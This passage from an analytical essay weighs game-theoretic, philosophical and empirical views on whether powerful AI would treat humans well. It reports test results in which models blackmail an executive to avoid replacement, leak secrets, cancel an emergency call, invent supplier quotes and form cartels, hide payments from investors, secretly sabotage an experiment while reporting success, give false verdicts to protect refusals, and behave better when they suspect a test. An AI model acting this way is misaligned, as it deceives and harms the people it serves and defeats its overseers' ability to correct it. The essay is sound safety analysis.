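Without rights, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

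Rights change only the last row, by making trade possible. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each side's total passes 5,000, more than either could get by attacking. The trades have to be small because no court could enforce one large treaty if either side broke it by destroying the other, since the destroyed side could not sue.

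Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs only a right not to be switched off would work less well. Humans would lose about as much from that right as the AI would gain, so the AI would expect them to take it back. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to continue it.

### How much trust does peace require?

Rights make peace possible in this game, but they don't guarantee it. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and compare the game to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either will go after a hare if he doubts the other will turn up.

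If peace is worth 5,001 to the AI, it does better by trading only when it is more than 99.9 percent sure that humans won't attack. If peace is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 percent sure. The two sides therefore need much less trust if they both expect to gain a lot from trade.

How long the two sides expect to trade matters just as much. The published model gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that giving later trades less weight would generally only mean that more of them were needed. But with their own figures, no number of trades could be enough in some cases. Suppose that after each trade there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the two sides will never deal with each other again, perhaps because the AI has found a robot to do the work. They can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each side, so an AI that could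 get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful partner would do better to attack.

Evidence from human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other for generations. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these conflicts was as far ahead of the other as a superintelligent machine would be of us.

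### When one side pulls ahead

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail with an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could defeat us with almost no losses and would need nothing we could sell. They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to be in that position. For example, it would have to win so quickly that people had no time to destroy the things it wanted.

They may be right that peace can survive a large gap in power, but the terms would get worse for the weaker side. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40 percent on average from fighting, so both would prefer an even peaceful split.

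Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. It can expect 72 percent from the war, and people can expect 8. Both would still gain from a settlement, but the AI would refuse any that left people with more than 28 percent. If it were 99 percent sure to win, and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, peace would still be possible, but on very unequal terms, with people keeping 2 percent at most.

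A growing gap is also dangerous before it becomes large. If people expect the AI to be stronger next year, they have a reason to attack it now, and it has a reason to prepare for an attack. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. They think the gains from trade can outweigh the fear. But an AI with property rights could use its earnings to become more powerful, so they suggest it should keep its rights only as long as it doesn't use its wealth to become better at harming humans. That condition would work while people could still enforce it.

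The argument from biology has a similar weakness. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone because hunting rodents is easier with the monkeys around. A wolf that could catch any rodent by itself would have less reason to hold back. Both strategic arguments therefore have the limit Hume described, since they give a strong agent reason to treat people fairly only while people can help or hurt it. After that, people depend on its kindness.

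### Pets and babies

Kindness from a stronger being might not be so bad. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that once computers had control, we would survive only if they let us, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. The magazine Entrepreneur quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He admitted that he didn't know how to build such a machine.

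Hinton thinks present systems are not like this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, not our well-being. He returned to the idea in Tenerife in October. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts a machine like a mother with an obedient assistant and with a tiger cub that might eat us once it grows up. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), Hinton also questioned whether a protective drive would last in a machine that could change its own code.

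If the machine cared about us for our own sake, it would have a reason to protect that concern, as it would any final goal. The greater danger is that it would damage this concern by accident, or that the concern was never very deep. Training could produce a machine that shows motherly care only while someone is grading it.

A baby also has less control over its mother than the comparison suggests. It can get her out of bed by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or which medicine it takes. Good parents gradually let their children make their own decisions, but if machines stayed far ahead of us, we might never reach that stage, however old and experienced we became.

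### A kind master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that an AI would still be humans' master even if it looked after them well. The argument draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests or opinions into account. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow. Similarly, a pet that is free to roam the house can do so only for as long as its owner allows.

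Sparrow argues that citizens can be free under a government only because they can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. We couldn't overthrow a superintelligent machine, so we would have no remedy if it stopped listening to us. This would be true even of a friendly machine that interfered only for our own good, or that asked what we wanted and then did it.

Sparrow thinks a machine that could harm us if it wanted to would dominate us, even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to. We would keep our freedom only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm us. We might not be able to build in such a restriction, and the restriction could be dangerous if the machine's fixed idea of our interests turned out to be wrong.

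Pettit suggests testing whether people are free by asking whether they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligent machine, however friendly it is. They would try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, in case it stopped being friendly. The manager might start wording her emails to the purchasing agent carefully to avoid displeasing it, as she might with a boss who could fire her on a whim.

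Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Someone might reasonably prefer a long and healthy life under a kind machine to a shorter one without it, and Sparrow allows that we might be right to accept such a life in some circumstances. But the argument shows that good values in the machine can't make us its equals if it has unlimited power. A machine that respected us could leave us the off switch and decline to take over every supplier account, but if it could reverse those decisions at any time, we would still depend on its goodwill. We would be more secure if something outside the machine could stop it, such as other machines of similar strength or people who had never given up control.

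### Should we be considerate first?

Some people think we could improve our chances by treating AI systems well now. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that people should align themselves with the needs of machines as well as the other way around. Degroot sees disturbing echoes of colonialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines, and thinks mutual alignment could give us a good future alongside minds more capable than ours.

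In *We're Toast*, a comment on Hinton's views, Duke (2026) questions whether being "just" and "nice" to a self-aware machine would ensure its good will. People often return kindness because they feel gratitude, care about their reputations and expect to meet again. A powerful machine might have none of these reasons. Even people don't always return a kindness once they are strong enough not to need another. In 1621, the Wampanoag people made peace with the English colonists at Plymouth and helped them to survive. By the end of a war over land and power 55 years later, the colonists had killed the son of the leader who made that peace and sold many Wampanoag into slavery.

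Consideration could still help indirectly. The writing that language models learn from increasingly includes accounts of how people treat AI. If people regularly kept their promises to AI systems, later systems would have evidence that such promises could be trusted. That could matter in the stag hunt, where peace depends on whether each side trusts the other. Our treatment of weaker beings in general would give a machine less reason for trust. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farms as evidence that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice.

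Kant would say that if a machine were a rational being with purposes of its own, we would have to respect it even if it never did anything for us in return. In his view, we would owe nothing to a machine that wasn't such a being, though we might still be polite to it. Nobody yet knows how to tell which kind of machine we have. In the meantime, the manager risks little by being honest with the wholesaler's agent, as long as she keeps a backup of the orders.

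## How do today's models treat people in tests and in use?

Whether the manager will ever need that backup depends partly on what the agent does when she gets in its way. Researchers have studied this mostly by putting models in charge of imaginary email accounts and businesses. The people in these tests are imaginary too, and a model that notices this may not behave as it would with real people.

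### An assistant about to be erased

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes 2025 experiments on 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled email for a fictional firm and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails Alex read showed that the firm was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system that shared the firm's new goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

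Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and GPT-4o in 15 percent. Llama 4 Maverick never did under its original instructions, but did in 12 percent of runs after a small addition to them.

The researchers then removed one motive at a time. When Alex had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86 percent of runs, while GPT-4.1 never did. Another version ruled out self-preservation, because Alex's job was safe and it had no influence to gain. Alex disagreed with the firm's new direction, however, and a contact claiming to be a like-minded competitor asked it for secret blueprints. Every model sent them in some runs, from 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

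When there was neither a threat nor a disagreement, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. This suggests that when the models acted against Kyle or his firm, it was generally because one of the two was blocking something Alex was pursuing.

In the most extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and Alex could cancel the automatic call for help. DeepSeek-R1 canceled it in 94 percent of runs and Opus 4 in 65 percent, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

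An agent in a real office would rarely have a motive, a secret and a deadline all at once. The researchers also blocked the decent alternatives: employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the board was out of reach, and anyone likely to succeed him agreed with him. The researchers kept rewriting the story to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The 96 percent rate therefore doesn't estimate how often Opus 4 would blackmail a real executive. The test is better evidence of how much weight a model gives Kyle's interests once it has a motive, a means and no better option. An agent that treated those interests as a firm limit would have let him replace it rather than blackmail him.

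The model may also have taken the emails as the opening of a drama and done what an AI in a drama would do, as *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests. This would explain the blackmail without any wish to survive, though Kyle would get the same email either way. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the assistant had a name other than Claude, as if safety training had improved the Claude character more than AI characters in general.

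Forbidding the behavior reduced it but did not stop it. When Opus 4 was instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its rate of blackmail fell from 96 to 37 percent and its rate of leaking from 96 to 75 percent.

### What a perfect score means

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning that none of them blackmailed Kyle. How far we can trust that score depends on how the models achieved it.

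Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on examples of an AI doing the right thing in dilemmas much like those in the test. This reduced misconduct across three such tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's moral reasoning, misconduct fell to 3 percent. Examples in which the AI instead advised a person facing a dilemma worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and improved the model's behavior elsewhere more.

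Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in unfamiliar situations Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. So a model can score well because it has learned how to behave in one kind of story. It can also score well by chance. A model that blackmails people in 3 percent of runs has about one chance in 20 of blackmailing no one in 100 runs.

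*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from outside the laboratory. It involved an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions and tools. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected a change the agent had proposed, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's goal, and no researcher had set up the conflict.

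### Invented quotes

An agent can gain something from suppliers and customers, so how it deals with them is a better test of whether it treats people as tools. Andon Labs, which runs the San Francisco shop, also has a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year.

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with a profit of $8,017.59, partly through dishonesty. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and deceived suppliers about its purchases. In one negotiation, it claimed to order everything from a single supplier. When the supplier offered a discount, the model replied that other distributors were much cheaper. According to Inc., Andon Labs says the model had made up those quotes.

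In another version, several models run competing vending machines in the same place. Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also steered competitors toward expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a steep markup.

The circumstances excuse some of this behavior. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and that it worked out it was in a simulation. A model that lies in a simulation might not cheat real customers. But many real owners would give an agent similar instructions without meaning it to lie about refunds. The wholesaler, for example, told its own agent to keep costs as low as possible.

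The cartels are weaker evidence about how models treat people. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, the competing models knew their rivals were AIs. A model that would never cheat a human shopkeeper might still be willing to cheat another program.

Later Claude models have not steadily improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8 and less price-fixing than by earlier models, though Opus 4.8 performed worse as a business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier behavior. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. Anthropic described the later Claude Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, but in the July round it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems'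 *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

Opus 4.8's results are slight evidence that honesty costs money in this game. If it does, training models on profit alone would tend to bring back the lying.

### The investors

The wholesaler's agent could ignore the manager's sleep because it neither helped nor hindered the agent. Lynch and colleagues created a similar situation with a fictional founder, Marcus, who is closing his startup and has quietly paid himself $35,000 of its money. In one run, GPT-5.5 had access to the record of this payment when an investor asked why the final payout looked low. At Marcus's request, it wrote a friendly reply that omitted the payment. It later replaced the payment in the accounts with a vague reserve. It refused only when Marcus wanted the minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment, and it never acknowledged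 that it was helping to deceive 11 investors.

In other runs, GPT-5.5 recognized the problem and declined to help. In one of them, it used Marcus's laptop to warn investors after he had told it to stop. The same model could therefore overlook the investors or disobey its user for their sake.

DeepSeek V4 altered company records to hide evidence in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in one. Lynch and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank models, because they refined each scenario against a few particular models. A slightly different scenario might have led the others to misbehave.

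### What is a life worth to a model?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much models value different people. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a certain number in another. They used the choices to score each outcome, then used the scores to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

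These figures are alarming, but a small difference in scores can produce a huge exchange rate because the calculation uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from one life to ten adds as much to the score as going from ten to 100. Suppose one Japanese life scores 3, one American life scores 2, and each tenfold increase adds 1. Ten American lives then score 3, so the rate is ten to one. If the number of lives affects the model's choices less, so that each tenfold increase adds only half a point, the same gap implies a rate of 100 to one. If the number had no effect and the model slightly favored Japan, it would seem to value Japanese lives infinitely more.

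The questions also forced the model to choose. Someone who values all lives equally has no basis for choosing when the numbers are the same, so a faint association with one country's name could decide the model's answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural preferences were highly unstable when the question format changed.

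Even if a model answers consistently, its answers might not predict what it would do. In the blackmail test, Grok 3 Beta wrote that using Kyle's affair against him was unethical, and then did it anyway.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two products, two academic papers or two films. A person had written one description and a language model the other. The models consistently favored the option with the machine-written description. Human judges showed a weaker preference for such descriptions, so better writing probably doesn't explain all of the models' preference.

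With this bias, the wholesaler's agent might pass over a grower who describes her leeks in her own words and choose a distributor who used ChatGPT. This could happen without any loyalty to other machines, because the agent may rate writing like its own as clearer. The grower could have a model rewrite her description, but she would then need one AI's help to be judged fairly by another.

Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

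### Disagreeing openly

Most people who ask a language model for something get help or an open refusal. A model that respected them would behave this way, but so would one that had only learned that polite help scores well. We can learn more from cases in which the model disagrees with the people in charge.

Lynch and colleagues invented a research project at an AI company. The agent objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the team hears the objection but decides to go ahead. An agent that treated the team as equals could accept the decision or openly refuse to take part. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it made the crucial step do nothing, reported success, and admitted the truth only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

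Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, but in 70 of those runs they blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Intervening openly is much better than sabotage, but it still takes the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

Claude models were less candid in another of the experiments. They had to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused to do so on moral grounds, because the instructions were to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. When told that a truthful verdict would help train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave a false verdict 74 percent of the time. When told that a false verdict would have that effect, it gave one only 3 percent of the time. Even when it could decline to answer, it gave a false verdict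 in 17 percent of cases where a truthful one would count against refusals.

Opus 4.8 could have told its developers that it objected. Instead, it gave them false verdicts, treating them much as the agent with the reassuring figures treated the manager. The transcripts all involved causes that Claude models tend to care about, so the lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models are more honest.

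It is harder to say how Opus 4.5 regarded Jenny, a fictional junior researcher. The model was playing Atlas, a company's assistant, and had good reason to think the company had published a misleading safety result. Leadership had told it to drop the matter, and it couldn't contact outsiders itself. It gave Jenny the evidence, told her other laboratories were relying on the result, and helped her word an innocent-looking question to them. It also warned her that she could be risking her job and said she didn't have to act.

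A good friend might do all of this. Atlas, though, had no other way to get the information out when it listed Jenny in its private reasoning as scared but possibly willing to act. Whether it was using her *merely* as a means depends on whether it would have accepted a firm refusal, and we can't tell because she never gave one.

Pachocki says OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers. We shouldn't assume that agents always refrain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a separate case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's discussed impersonating a wiki's moderators.

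### When a model suspects a test

AISI, the British government institute, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. A model can consider this without believing it, and a cautious one might also do so during real work. If it always suspected a test, it might behave well all the time. The worry is that a model could tell tests from real work and behave worse when it thinks the situation is real.

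Anthropic looked for this by telling Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before dealing with Kyle. In 500 runs, it classified the situation as a test 65 percent of the time and as real 21 percent of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5 percent of the runs it classified as tests and 55.1 percent of those it classified as real. This doesn't prove that believing the situation was real made it behave worse, because the model classified the runs itself. A leaning toward blackmail may have made it more likely to classify the situation as real.

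A more direct experiment is to suppress the internal activity that represents being tested and see what changes. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7 percent. The zero rate therefore seems to have depended partly on the model recognizing the test. The model did not resort to blackmail in the other 93 percent of runs, which is mildly encouraging, but it may still have recognized the test in some of them.

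Suspicion of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is. It might cheat a customer because it thinks the customer isn't real, or act as a villain because the story seems to call for one. In 12 of its 20 runs on the research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspicion had any effect.

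### From these models to stronger ones

One example is enough to show that a behavior is possible, and a more capable model could write a threatening email at least as easily as Opus 4. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to prevent blackmail either. Opus 4 was among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, and no model in the test blackmailed more often. Later Claude models stopped blackmailing in the test after their developers changed the training.

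The rates are a much poorer guide to how stronger systems will behave. Pachocki points out that as models become smarter, they work with higher-level concepts and in settings less like their training, so it is harder to be sure that the values they learned will still guide them. Sonnet 4.5 had this problem on a small scale, behaving well in familiar dilemmas but worse in unfamiliar ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

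The tests also offered the models very little power, far less than a real chance to take control, which nobody can safely test. Blackmail might have kept Alex running for a while, but it wouldn't have put Alex beyond the firm's control. Blackmailing an executive to avoid being erased also doesn't show that a model wants to rule the world.

Lynch and colleagues want researchers to agree on fixed scenarios that don't favor any one company's models. Running these on each new generation of models, with and without suppressing their awareness of being tested, would be more informative than any single score. If the gap between the two results grew as models became more capable, it would suggest that their good behavior increasingly depended on believing they were being tested.

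The manager could test the agent herself by announcing a change of suppliers and seeing whether it argues, complies or quietly works around her. She would learn something about how it treats a manager who can still switch it off.
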